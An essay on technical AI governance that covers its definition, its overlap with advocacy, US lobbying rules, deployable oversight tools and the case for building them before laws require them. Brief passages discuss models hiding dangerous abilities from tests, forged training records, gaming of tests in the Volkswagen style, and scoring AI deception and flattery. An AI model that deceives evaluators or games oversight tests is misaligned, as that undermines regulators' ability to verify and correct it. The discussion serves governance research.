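# Technical AI governance and building safety tools before regulation

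## What technical AI governance is and how it differs from advocacy

Technical AI governance is technical analysis and tool-building that supports the effective governance of artificial intelligence. Examples include a method for checking which country an AI chip is in and a simulation of whether a company could train a large model on scattered hardware without regulators noticing. The people who do this work come mostly from computer science, hardware engineering, cryptography and security. They hope that regulators, auditors, treaty negotiators and AI companies will use what they make.

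The usual definition comes from *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a survey with more than thirty authors. It uses "technical" to cover the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields, and "AI governance" to mean the processes and structures through which people make, carry out and enforce decisions about AI. An earlier post by AI Safety Fundamentals, a provider of courses on AI risk, had already described technical work whose main value lies in helping governance succeed. The post cited one expert's estimate that only 8 to 15 people were doing such work full-time with large-scale risks in mind, and an update in April 2023 raised the guess to between 18 and 25. By 2026 the field had its second workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main venues in AI research, but Soder and Wei's proposal for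 it, *Second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research*, still described the field as lacking a consistent venue.

Reuel and colleagues describe three ways technical AI governance can help a government. First, it can identify a need for action. For example, someone who tracks progress in AI video generation can give early warning of convincing deepfakes. Second, it can inform decisions, such as whether to make developers register their models or only disclose facts about them, where the better choice may depend on technical details. Third, it can improve the options for enforcement and compliance by supplying the means to carry out a rule that would otherwise not be put into practice. Reuel and colleagues suggest a parallel in banking, where banks already buy software for compliance and their supervisors buy it for enforcement.

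Figures from a Stanford index of what AI developers publish, cited in the conference talk *An Overview of Technical AI Governance* (Bucknall, 2025), show how badly governments need the information. Developers scored an average of 89% for reporting what their models can do, 47% for risks, 31% for mitigations and 15% for effects on the world. The last score may be low partly because developers have no good way of measuring those effects either. Bucknall added that governments need this information as much to decide to leave AI alone as to decide to regulate it. The talk's example of policy running ahead of engineering was watermarking, which officials took up before anyone knew whether it could survive tampering.

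### Six capacities and four targets

Reuel and colleagues arrange the field as a grid of six capacities and four targets. The capacities are things a government or an auditor needs to be able to do. The targets are data, compute (the chips and data centers that train and run AI), models and algorithms, and deployment (when people use the system).

| Capacity | What it means | A plain example |
|---|---|---|
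| Assessment | Evaluating a system's abilities, risks and effects on society | Testing whether a model can help someone break into a computer network |
| Access | Letting outsiders reach a model, its data or its usage records at an acceptable cost to privacy | Letting an auditor run approved queries on a training dataset without handing over a copy |
| Verification | Checking a claim without relying on the word of whoever makes it | Confirming that a developer trained a model on the dataset it named |
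| Security | Protecting the parts of an AI system from theft, tampering and unauthorized use | Stopping a thief from copying a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work |
| Operationalization | Turning a principle or a legal goal into a technical requirement | Deciding which computations count toward a legal threshold on training |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Tracking how AI develops and what it does across the whole industry | Keeping a database of AI incidents |

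Verification, for example, takes a different form for each of the four targets. For data, it means confirming what went into a model. For compute, it means establishing where a chip is or what kind of job it is running. For models, it means checking whether a system has the properties its maker advertises, and for deployment, whether the version the public uses is the one that passed the audit. Assessment, access and security also take a different form for each target, while operationalization and ecosystem monitoring span all four at once.

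Assessment and verification are easy to confuse. Assessment includes working out what a model's training data contains, while verification means confirming or refuting a specific claim, such as that a particular model was trained on a particular dataset. Verification needs a stated claim to check, which is one reason it fits naturally with legal requirements and treaties.

The grid lists problems rather than ready-made tools. Reuel and colleagues attach 101 sample research questions to it and call many of the tools hypothetical and speculative. They also warn that the capacities can conflict, since wide access to a model makes it harder to secure. Later researchers have still kept the scheme. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), for example, uses the six capacities to sort the problems of AI in diplomacy, and finds that governments have too little external access to scrutinize the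 systems they deploy.

A fair amount of the work shows that a tool cannot do what a policy requires. *Position* (2026), which places itself within technical AI governance, argues that tests of a model's behavior cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands. It sorts evidence by how deeply an outsider can inspect the model, from watching its outputs, to reading documentation, to having partial and then full access to its internals. Reuel and colleagues had already explained part of the reason. When a model fails to show a dangerous ability in testing, the tester cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the prompts failed to bring it out, so such tests give only a lower bound on what the model might do.

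### Alignment research and policy research

Alignment research tries to make an AI system safer by getting it to pursue what its developers and users intend. Reuel and colleagues do not count work aimed directly at this goal as technical AI governance. For example, an alignment researcher might train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, while a governance researcher might build the test a regulator uses to confirm that the version on sale reliably refuses them.

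At a Washington conference in March 2026, Stephen Casper of MIT gave one reason the second job is needed even if the first goes well. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, which organized the conference, wrote it up in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026* (2026). OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with careful safeguards. Four months later another developer released Stable Diffusion openly and without content filters, and within two days it had become the main tool for making non-consensual sexual images. OpenAI's safeguards had no effect on Stable Diffusion. Casper concluded that safety can only be a property of the whole ecosystem of models, not of any single model.

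The boundary between technical governance and safety work is blurry, most of all in security, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge. For example, making a model's published weights resist malicious retraining is safety work, but it also gives a government something to ask for short of banning publication. Reuel and colleagues count such work as governance only where it supports governance in this way, so the same engineering can fall on either side depending on its intended use.

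Non-technical policy research is easier to separate from technical AI governance. It draws on law, economics, political science and philosophy to study issues such as lost jobs, inequality, shifts in national power and races between states. If several AI agents interact and somebody suffers a loss, lawyers may be unable to decide who should pay until someone can answer the technical question of which agent's action caused it. Technical work also depends on non-technical research. Reuel and colleagues give the example of deciding which countries get a say in international AI governance, which engineering cannot settle.

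### Three tests for advocacy

Advocacy is work meant to persuade officials, legislators or the public to adopt a particular policy. It often concerns the same chips, models and companies as technical AI governance, so the two are easier to distinguish by what the work produces, whether it takes a side on whether a policy should be adopted, and who starts the exchange than by subject matter.

In 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI, had six papers at a machine-learning workshop. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Robi Rahman and Sabiha Tajdari built a classifier that uses signs such as memory use and power consumption to detect when a graphics chip is training a model. It never reads what is on the chip. Someone who opposes every limit on AI training could run that classifier and measure how often it errs,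 but could only argue with a statement that governments ought to limit training.

Plenty of technical AI governance takes the form of papers, though, and for these it matters more whether the authors take a side. Reuel and colleagues say they avoid any position on whether the governance proposals they discuss are desirable. Another of the MIRI papers, by Aaron Scher, analyzes more than 20 ways that states could verify limits on AI research, from reviews of training code to international search warrants, and recommends no specific limits. A further sign of research is that the answer can come out badly for the researcher's friends. Rahman's simulations found that a determined developer could pass the highest training threshold now in regulation, 10^26 operations, with under $4 billion of hardware in clusters too small to trigger monitoring. That is awkward news for anyone who wants to govern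 AI through its chips, as MIRI does. (Rahman goes on to suggest countermeasures, such as chip tracking and whistleblower programs.)

An institution can stay neutral on policy even when its staff take positions. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that it takes no institutional positions on public policy and that the views on its page *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by its fellows Singer and Munga (2026), are the authors' own. The page is about a review of the science of AI risk. That review makes no specific policy recommendations, according to *International AI safety report 2026* (2025, updated 2026) from Australia's Department of Industry.

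That review also passes the test of who starts the exchange, because the nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, England, mandated the series, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and the experts kept full discretion over the content. Advocates more often have to approach governments themselves. Bucknall's talk described something in between, where engineers and officials go back and forth. Engineers propose several ways of counting the computation behind a model. Officials look at how many models each method would cover, decide that they want only a handful, and ask the engineers to try again.

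This last test, who approached whom, works poorly for tools built before any law requires them. Almost by definition, no government has asked for such tools, so by this test alone an unsolicited chip-tracking device looks like lobbying. Whether the builder takes a side seems a more telling test, and who approached whom is best treated as supporting evidence.

### Lobbying under US tax law

American tax law has to draw a similar line precisely, because a charity that lobbies too much can lose its tax exemption. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule C (Form 990)* (2025) describes two kinds of lobbying. A message to a legislator, or to an official who helps shape legislation, is direct lobbying if it refers to specific legislation and reflects a view on it. A message to the public is grassroots lobbying if it meets both conditions and also encourages people to act, for instance by telling them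 to contact their senators or supplying a petition. "Specific legislation" includes a proposal that no one has introduced yet, if the charity supports or opposes it. Writing software or testing a chip is neither kind of lobbying, because it is not a message about legislation.

Two exceptions bear directly on research. The first covers nonpartisan analysis, study or research, which may argue for a position if it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own view. The Treasury regulation, available in the eCFR (the online edition of federal rules), illustrates this with many examples about pesticides. In one, a group publishes a study concluding that a pesticide is extremely harmful and that a pending Senate ban is much needed. The study also names the undecided senators. It does not count as lobbying, but it would if the group added a sentence asking readers to write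 to those senators. A fact sheet that leaves out the contrary experiments also falls outside the exception.

A charity's later use of its research can change whether that research counts as lobbying. The regulation gives the example of a group that spends $5,000 on a balanced report, doesn't distribute it at first, and then mails it to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to press for a bill. Both the report and the letter count as lobbying. If the group had first sent the report to universities and newspapers without such a letter, only the cost of the later copying and mailing would count.

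The other exception covers technical advice. A charity is not engaged in direct lobbying when it replies to a written request from a governmental body, or from a committee or subdivision of one. A request from a single senator's staff does not qualify, so a charity that answers one with its view of a bill is lobbying unless another exception applies. Federal grants have a similar rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations* explains that grant money may not pay for lobbying unless Congress authorizes it, but that technical or factual information about the grant's work is exempt when someone has made a documented request for it.

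A charity can also lobby openly within a budget. Most charities may choose what the IRS calls the expenditure test, by filing a one-page form, though churches and private foundations may not. The IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity* gives the schedule, and a law-firm paper of June 2026, from Political Law Briefing (2026), lists the same rates. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its exempt purposes, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next and 5% of anything further, up to a ceiling of $1 million. For a charity that spends $2 million:

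$100,000 + $75,000 + $50,000 + (5% × $500,000) = $250,000

Grassroots lobbying can make up at most a quarter of the $250,000 limit, or $62,500. If the charity spent $300,000 on lobbying in a year, it would owe a 25% tax on the extra $50,000, or $12,500. It would lose its exemption if its lobbying over four years averaged more than 150% of the limit, or $375,000 a year. The budget used to calculate the limit excludes some costs, chiefly those of a separate fundraising unit, so a charity with a $2 million budget and $200,000 of such costs could spend only $240,000 on lobbying. A charity that never chooses the expenditure test has no fixed limit. Instead, the IRS judges whether lobbying is a "substantial part" of its activities, considering both time and money.

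The IRS definition of lobbying is still a poor definition of advocacy, because it leaves much advocacy out. Alliance for Justice's *The Nonpartisan Analysis, Study, or Research Exception to IRS Lobbying Rules* recommends the research exception to nonprofits because it lets them do the most advocacy with the least counted as lobbying. The definition of "legislation" also excludes the rules of executive agencies, so a charity could spend all year urging the Commerce Department to require location checks on chips and report no lobbying for it. Alliance for Justice's *administrative advocacy* page describes such efforts as advocacy that falls outside the IRS definition of lobbying, but warns that state and local disclosure laws may differ.

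### Where the line blurs

Builders favor some policies by choosing what to build. A classifier that detects AI training is very useful to a government that wants to restrict training, but of little use to one that wants companies to compensate artists. MIRI has proposed an international agreement that would restrict training, and its team has been developing the detection and monitoring methods that such an agreement would need. The classifier may work well whatever policy its builders prefer, but if most of the funding goes to one kind of tool, an official who has to act quickly won't have alternatives ready. Some tools also serve purposes that their builders would dislike. Reuel and colleagues note that hardware for monitoring the largest AI projects could also help someone spy on individuals with legitimate uses for their chips.

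Organizations routinely do both kinds of work. One of the same six MIRI papers, by Peter Barnett, warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait, and urges them to start tracking chips now. Reuel and colleagues decline to judge policies but attach a two-page policy brief. One co-author's think tank, interface, then published a summary, also titled *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. The summary cautions against purely technical fixes, and it mildly advocates for the field itself by recommending that governments fund technical AI governance.

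A single talk sometimes combines technical work and advocacy. At the Washington conference, Dominic Rizzo of zeroRISC presented an open-source security chip as mature and commercially viable, then argued that chip makers who follow the relevant standards should be protected from liability. People who debate whether research or advocacy deserves more resources assume they can tell the two apart. That is usually possible for a particular paper or device, but often not for a whole organization.

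### What makes a tool deployable

As a working definition, a deployable tool is one tested well enough that a government could run it or require it within months. A prototype shows that something can work, but officials also need to know how reliable the tool is, what it costs, how well it resists attempts to cheat it, who will operate it, and whether anyone has written down exactly what it must do.

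Evaluations of AI systems tend to be unreliable. At the Washington conference, Anka Reuel gave the example of an AI agent that screens people for benefits, with a reported accuracy of 90%. Given the uncertainty in the test, the true figure could be anywhere from 72% to 100%. An agency would struggle to base a rule on such a wide range. Even a small error rate produces many errors at scale. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless jobs, and a data center runs 10,000 harmless jobs a day, inspectors will have 100 false alarms every day.

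Bucknall raised another problem at the same event. AI companies may switch between versions of a model, or serve a compressed one at busy times, without telling anyone. Users cannot reliably tell which version answered, so an evaluator's result may describe a system the public no longer uses.

A method can be sound in theory but too inefficient to use in practice. Reuel and colleagues report that state-of-the-art techniques for running AI on encrypted data, which could let several parties share control of a model, slow the computation about a hundredfold. No frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) will accept that performance penalty for an ordinary product. Two of the MIRI papers have titles saying that their methods avoid such a penalty, which suggests that the people building these tools are aware of the problem.

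A secure tool must work even when someone has a motive to cheat. In 2021 researchers proposed "proof of learning", a record that a developer would keep during training to show that it had done the computation. By 2023 other researchers had found ways to forge these records with little computation. For enforcement hardware, AI Safety Fundamentals wanted devices that are secure, private and cheap, and that both resist and reveal tampering. It conceded that a completely tamper-proof device may be impossible, and that one too expensive to tamper with at scale might be enough.

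Engineers tend to put off deciding who will operate the systems they design. In another of the MIRI papers, Naci Cankaya and colleagues propose to tap every wire into and out of an AI data center and send digital fingerprints of the traffic to another site, so that auditors can later challenge the owner to reproduce the traffic. An organization has to hold those fingerprints, issue the challenges and decide what to do when the answers do not match. It needs staff, legal authority and the trust of both sides, which a paper cannot provide.

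A written specification defines what companies must do to comply, and lets a second manufacturer build the same thing. Reuel and colleagues found the existing guidance from the US standards institute NIST and the international body ISO too general to check an AI system against objectively. More precise standards take time to write. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab told the Washington conference that Europe's formal standards for its AI Act, under way since 2021, had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and that there were now proposals to delay the obligations until late 2027. A less formal Code of Practice, which a group with expert chairs began writing in September 2024, was approved on August 1, 2025, one day before the duties it covers took effect.

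Rizzo's security chip comes closer than most to meeting all five conditions. It is a "root of trust", a small component that checks which software a device is running and can confirm this to outsiders. Versions from the open-source OpenTitan project already work at scale in Chromebooks and data centers, which settles most doubts about reliability and cost. But confirming what software a laptop is running is not yet enough to confirm what an AI company did during a training run. A government would have to specify that further task and find someone to run it before it could require the chip for that purpose.

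## Why researchers build tools before a law asks for them

The case for building tools before any law asks for them is that governments will not have time to build them once they decide to act. It rests on three premises:

1. A government cannot enforce a rule if it cannot measure whether anyone follows it.
2. A usable tool takes longer to build than political attention to a problem lasts.
3. Officials under pressure adopt whatever is at hand.

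If all three hold, a team that starts work when a crisis hits will finish after officials have settled for something worse or gone without. The early essay *AI Governance Needs Technical Work* called for engineering that would make AI regulation and international agreements enforceable.

Each premise has exceptions. Some laws don't require measurement tools, such as those that forbid companies to punish whistleblowers or require developers to publish their safety plans. Lead times also vary. Europe's formal AI standards have been in development since 2021, but its Code of Practice took less than a year. The third premise is about politics, and the source usually cited for it is a book about American health and transport policy.

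### Kingdon's policy windows

In the late 1970s, the political scientist John Kingdon interviewed Washington officials, congressional staff and lobbyists over four years. The resulting book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), tries to explain why a proposal can circulate for years without effect and then become law within months. Kingdon argues that problems, proposals and politics develop largely independently, and that a policy usually needs all three to align at the same time.

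People start to see a condition as a problem because of a statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing program. Meanwhile, specialists suggest and combine proposals, and drop most of them. Those that survive tend to be technically feasible, affordable and acceptable to the politicians who would have to vote for them. Political conditions change independently, through elections, changes of administration and shifts in the public mood. A policy window opens when a pressing problem or a political change gives a prepared proposal a chance of being adopted. Someone whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur then has to connect the proposal to the problem before the window closes. It can close because officials think they have dealt with the problem, news coverage shifts to other issues, a sympathetic official leaves, or nobody had a workable proposal ready.

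In Kingdon's account, a policy needs a problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics at the same time. Tool builders focus on the proposal because they think it is what's missing. An AI incident might create the problem and the politics overnight, but nobody can develop and test a method of checking what a data center is running that quickly. Kingdon's account only partly supports them, though. Feasibility is one condition among several, and even a feasible proposal needs a policy entrepreneur, who is in practice an advocate. Extra work on whichever of the three is already plentiful achieves little, and much of the dispute between tool builders and advocates is about which one is scarce.

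### Better measurement and lower cost

Jacob Steinhardt runs Transluce, a nonprofit that builds software for examining AI systems. He thinks technology can create some of the demand for governance by improving measurement and lowering costs. He therefore thinks people with strong technical skills should build such technology rather than do policy work with no technical basis or alignment research that ignores governance.

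The chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can drive without going anywhere, is an example of measurement. The rollers resist the wheels about as much as a road would, so a laboratory can put every model through the same simulated trip and compare how much fuel each burns. Steinhardt credits the dynamometer with making US fuel-economy standards possible. The history also fits Kingdon's account well. The Environmental Protection Agency was already running cars on dynamometers to check their exhaust when the oil embargo of 1973 made fuel a national problem, and Congress built its 1975 fuel-economy law on the agency's existing test. But a test can also mislead, as it did when Volkswagen later programmed diesel cars to recognize the laboratory test and fully control their pollution only then.

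A compulsory standard is much easier to pass when compliance is cheap. Pasteurization, which means heating milk to kill germs, is an example. Subsidized milk depots first showed that people wanted safe milk, and commercial dairies then invested and brought the price down. Steinhardt says compulsory standards have since greatly reduced typhoid outbreaks.

Steinhardt wants public scores for AI behaviors such as deception and flattery, so that developers compete on them as carmakers compete on fuel economy. Steinhardt also wants evaluation to take less labor. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, often needs person-months for a single set of tests. Another kind of tool would run an auditor's tests inside a sealed part of a computer, from which the auditor could not copy the model's weights. Companies would then have less reason to refuse an audit.

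Measurements of AI become outdated faster than measurements of cars. When Steinhardt praised METR's estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete, they showed that length doubling about every seven months. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Researchers who build an evaluation years ahead of a law may have to rebuild it before the law passes.

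Steinhardt's methane example is the easiest to check. Methane is a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas sites, and satellites can now trace a large leak to a particular operator. Steinhardt says that operators now repair major leaks within days of detection, and that satellite imaging led the EU to require satellite-verified standards for imported fossil fuels.

Since 2023, the UN's Methane Alert and Response System has sent governments and companies free alerts about large methane leaks. Only about 12% of the alerts received a response in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Responding to Satellite Notifications from the Methane Alert and Response System*. Even the IEA's recommended timetable, which it calls ambitious, allows 30 days for the most urgent cases. Still, the alerts have helped stop emissions from 41 large sources in 11 countries, which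 had released an estimated 1.2 million tonnes of methane, according to Baker's *UN satellite programme curbs more than 40 methane 'super-emitters' since 2023*. To improve the response rate, the IEA recommends that governments give the officials who receive alerts clear legal authority to make operators answer and act.

The EU's methane import rules do not require satellites either. According to a document on the Council of the EU's website, the law leaves open what evidence an importer may use to show compliance. Argus Media, a commodity news service, also found that the law sets out no verification system or standard for calculating emissions. Satellite imaging did make leaks visible, as Steinhardt says, but most governments have not yet acted on what it shows.

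### Rules that assumed missing tools

Governments had issued AI rules that depended on tools nobody had. *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared what researchers could do at the time with the requirements of the EU's AI Act, two US documents from the Biden administration and two Chinese regulations.

Governments have set rules and goals for AI before there were reliable tools to carry them out. The EU AI Act required developers to notify regulators of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, but nobody had a way to verify whether a company was training a large model. The Act also required developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art tools, but for many risks no evaluation existed. China told providers of recommendation algorithms to stop "negative information"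 from spreading, although researchers had shown that users could get around the safeguards on AI models. The US promised people a say in how AI systems used their data, but outsiders usually could not tell whether a model's training data included a given person's records, let alone how those records had influenced the model.

Researchers have since partly filled some of these gaps. The classifier from the MIRI workshop papers is a prototype for detecting AI training. Europe's Code of Practice spells out the evaluation duties in more detail. METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute now test frontier models, and Transluce has released Docent, a tool that speeds up the analysis of what AI agents did during a test. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, the research agenda promised in the survey, soon followed. Steinhardt still finds that developers largely decide how to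 measure their own systems, because there is no reproducible set of tests that a regulator could impose on all of them.

The 2024 survey is also evidence against the first premise, at least in its simplest form. Legislators passed the rules before they could measure compliance, so the missing tools delayed enforcement but not the laws themselves.

### Radical optionality

A tool is also useless to a government with nobody qualified to run it. Reuel, Soder and colleagues give the example of Boeing's 737 MAX. Engineers at the US aviation regulator did not fully understand the flight software later implicated in two crashes, so the regulator classed it as low-risk and did not examine it more closely.

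In the essay *Radical Optionality* (April 2026), Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build this kind of competence now and avoid overregulating in the short term. They assume that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution has a real chance of arriving within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to regulate it. They also assume that governments will inevitably oversee a technology of such military importance to some degree, and that the institutions they need to do so will take years to build.

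They argue that governments should therefore prepare to regulate without yet committing to particular restrictions. Developers would send confidential reports on their most advanced models to a federal agency, and whistleblowers would get legal protection. Congress would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, a permanent legal basis and more money. Agencies would hire faster and might keep a reserve corps of outside experts for emergencies.

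Winter and Bullock also want regulators to have the power to update definitions. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the threshold much faster than legislators, who would have needed a new bill.

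The word "radical" refers to the budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to spend almost without limit, because even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify its cost many times over. This argument seems too broad. Almost any project has some small chance of helping, so officials cannot use the argument to decide which to fund first, and their time is limited even if money is not. Winter and Bullock do set one limit, since they count harm to innovation against a measure.

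Some people fear that a regulator with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that their proposals mainly provide information and staff, and that elected politicians should supervise the agencies. They left expanded emergency powers off their list because of the risk of government abuse. They also welcome private oversight, including by the independent verifiers that some states have considered, but expect that a competent government office will still have to license or supervise the private overseers.

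Dean Ball, the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, favors a smaller role for government in AI than Winter and Bullock do. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Ball took seriously the possibility that superintelligence is coming soon but thought most governance proposals were premature. He preferred layered technical defenses and private governance. One attraction of tools is that people who disagree about the law can still agree to build them. Ball, Winter and Bullock could all support work on better evaluations, for example.

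### The case for advocacy instead

The opposing view is that researchers have already produced more ideas than anyone is promoting. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, makes this case in the seven-post series *An Activist View of AI Governance* (2025). Green-Lowe argues that good policies do not spread or pass by themselves, and that the main problem is AI developers' bad incentives, which take political effort more than knowledge to change.

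Green-Lowe compares researchers to surveyors on a building site. One surveyor can make a thousand carpenters more productive, but five surveyors and one carpenter will build few houses. Abstract research helps even less directly. It may help a policy analyst, who helps someone draft a bill, who helps a lobbyist promote it, and the benefit shrinks at every step.

In one post, Green-Lowe lists eleven "orphaned" policies, ideas that someone had proposed but nobody had worked out in detail and taken to the people who could adopt them. For example, lawyers suggested in 2021 that the US government promise not to prosecute AI companies under antitrust law for discussing safety standards, but Green-Lowe found that nobody had drafted the letter for the responsible official to sign. Others include compulsory insurance for developers, a crisis hotline between governments, and a clause committing AI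 companies to share extreme profits. Green-Lowe urges researchers to write actual bills and contracts, with numbers and named agencies.

Some of the orphaned policies need technical work as well as lobbying. On monitoring chips, Green-Lowe complains that the literature has no concrete estimates of how much each hardware feature would cost or how long it would take to develop. One proposal on autonomous weapons would ban those under 400 grams, but Green-Lowe suspects that this figure comes from an 1868 declaration about exploding musket balls, and someone needs to work out a better one. The list is therefore a better reason to make research more specific than to do less of it.

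In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Segerie (2026) argues that companies already neglect the safety measures they know about. Segerie heads the French think tank CeSIA and discloses a professional interest in the argument. In ratings by the nonprofit SaferAI, the best developer scored 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59%. Segerie also estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. Of 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

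SaferAI's scores support both sides. The gap between 35% and 59% represents existing measures that companies could adopt if someone forced them to. But the remaining 41 points would require practices that no rated company had, and advocates cannot demand a practice that nobody has worked out.

In the comments, a reader asked Segerie about Milton Friedman's view that what governments do in a crisis depends on the ideas lying around at the time. Segerie partly agreed, but answered that officials pick up plans that already have champions and come from people they trust, which is close to what Kingdon found. Segerie also thinks that basic methods for verifying AI agreements are already good enough to start with, so governments need not wait for better ones. But Segerie's post also calls for some engineering, including a shared library of safety techniques that smaller developers could install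 cheaply. Steinhardt's cost mechanism is another reason to do this kind of work.

### Counting researchers and advocates

Much of the dispute depends on Green-Lowe's count of 202.5 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Green-Lowe went through organizations' websites and LinkedIn profiles and sorted people by job title, splitting managers between the two groups where necessary. Green-Lowe also made what the post calls a "snap judgment" about who worked on AI governance at all. The list of names was not published, so outsiders cannot easily check the sorting.

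Green-Lowe's count excludes the ten staff of the Center for AI Policy, which was running out of money, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. It also excludes 64 research positions at three British organizations whose work bears on US policy. One ratio below comes from the post's own adjustment for researchers who spend a tenth of their time on advocacy and are half as effective at it as a professional. The others are calculated from the post's figures.

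| Assumption | Researchers | Advocates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green-Lowe's count | 202.5 | 55.75 | 3.6 |
| Add the Center for AI Policy's staff as advocates | 202.5 | 65.75 | 3.1 |
| Add Epoch AI's staff as researchers | 224.5 | 55.75 | 4.0 |
| Add the British researchers | 266.5 | 55.75 | 4.8 |
| Count researchers' part-time advocacy | about 182 | about 66 | 2.8 |

Researchers outnumber advocates in every row, so the basic finding looks sound for the United States in 2025. Segerie's figure of 3.6 is the same count repeated a year later, so it is not new evidence. Segerie would like a ratio closer to one to one, or even three advocates for each researcher.

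The ratio cannot show how useful one more advocate or one more researcher would be, because that depends on what each would do. The surveyor comparison assumes that research only makes advocates more efficient, but a researcher who makes a test cheap enough for companies to adopt voluntarily changes their behavior without any lobbying. The count also covers only people who favor some governance of AI and leaves out the industry's lobbyists, who may affect the outcome more than either group.

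The ratio is even less informative about tool building, because it counts engineers who test chips together with fellows who write about treaties. The only figure for tool builders alone is a guess by AI Safety Fundamentals that 18 to 25 people worked full-time on technical governance in 2023. The guess and the ratio use different dates and definitions, and the field has grown since. Still, if the guess was even roughly right, advocates may well have outnumbered tool builders, and Green-Lowe's complaint about too much research would mostly apply to other kinds of research.

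Another of Segerie's counts shows how much a result can depend on definitions. Segerie's team searched 1,534 submissions to a UN consultation on AI and found the word "takeover" in only one. A reader then had an AI model check every submission for concern about losing control of AI, in any wording, and found it in 108, still only 7%. Segerie replied that only about nine described a threat to humanity's existence or its control of its own future.

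Everyone in this dispute recommends the work they already do. Steinhardt runs an organization that builds tools, Green-Lowe was raising money for advocacy, and Segerie meets ministers' advisers. Any of them could still be right, but this overlap is a reason to look at what has delayed policies.

### When a missing tool blocks a policy

Building a tool does not always lead governments to require its use. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and the White House's AI Action Plan mentions this screening, but Segerie points out that no government has made it compulsory.

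Another policy barely needed a tool, and a better way to detect training runs would not have kept it from failing. The Biden administration proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety tests and security measures to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. The companies suggested changes but did not object to the basic idea. Some conservatives objected to the legal basis, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal, and the government dropped the proposal.

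The EU's methane law is a harder case, because some of what importers needed to comply really was missing. From January 1, 2027, importers of oil, gas and coal were to show that their suppliers monitored and reported methane to EU standards. The industry association Eurogas complained in its *Industry position on DG ENER Guidance on penalties and compliance pathways* (2026) that key elements for compliance were unavailable or undeveloped, and said that industry and governments had been pointing this out since before the crisis in the Middle East. Outside the gas industry, *Fake It ‘til You Make It?* (Rorke and Porterfield, 2026) also blamed a lack of basic guidance and a rushed timetable.

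Importers needed accredited verifiers, so satellites would not have filled the gap. National accreditation bodies were reluctant to approve any verifiers without an agreed EU framework. Campaigners argued in AirClim's *Joint CSO letter Energy Council 25 June 2026* (2026) that the European Commission had the authority to fix this by issuing guidance that an existing international protocol met the law's criteria. They said this would start accreditation "within months, not years."

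On November 19, 2026, EU negotiators agreed to delay methane rules for fossil fuel importers. The Council of the EU's *Methane regulation* (2026) describes the change as a targeted amendment to protect energy supplies. The amendment moves importers' monitoring duties to January 2029, as The Brussels Times' *EU delays methane rules for fossil fuel imports, citing energy-market pressures* (2026) reports, and a related reporting duty from August 2028 to August 2030. Parliament approved the deal a week later by 341 votes to 224. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back 2-year delay of methane monitoring for EU's energy importers* (2026), the Commission had proposed a postponement after importers warned that they might not find enough compliant fuel while markets were tight and prices were rising.

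The law also faced political pressure. The US Department of Energy called it a "non-tariff trade barrier," Argus Media reported. According to *The Methane Regulation has been postponed*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, the Commission "bowed to pressure" from industry and producer countries when it first proposed a one-year delay. The final delay was two years.

If the campaigners are right about the timing, the missing framework explains a delay of some months, and politics and fuel prices explain most of the rest. A complaint is more likely to be an excuse when the delay is much longer than the time needed to supply the missing piece. The objectors' requests are another useful sign. A company that wants to comply will press for a standard or a test, while one that wants to avoid the rule will press for postponement and show little interest in the standard once someone offers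 it. Many companies will do some of both.

A modest argument for building tools early is that a ready tool removes one respectable reason to delay regulation, though it may not create political will. The excuse that compliance is impossible works only if it is partly true. Had the EU approved a framework for verifiers in 2024, importers could still have complained about prices, but they could not have said that compliance was impossible. To remove that excuse, a tool has to include the dull parts, such as an accreditation scheme and a written standard, which are easy to neglect while building a sensor.

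### The charge of techno-solutionism

Techno-solutionism is the habit of treating social or political problems as if they were technical. The writer Evgeny Morozov made the criticism well known in *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). In AI governance, the criticism is that engineers will reduce hard questions to whatever they can measure, and that governments will then buy a tool to avoid making a decision.

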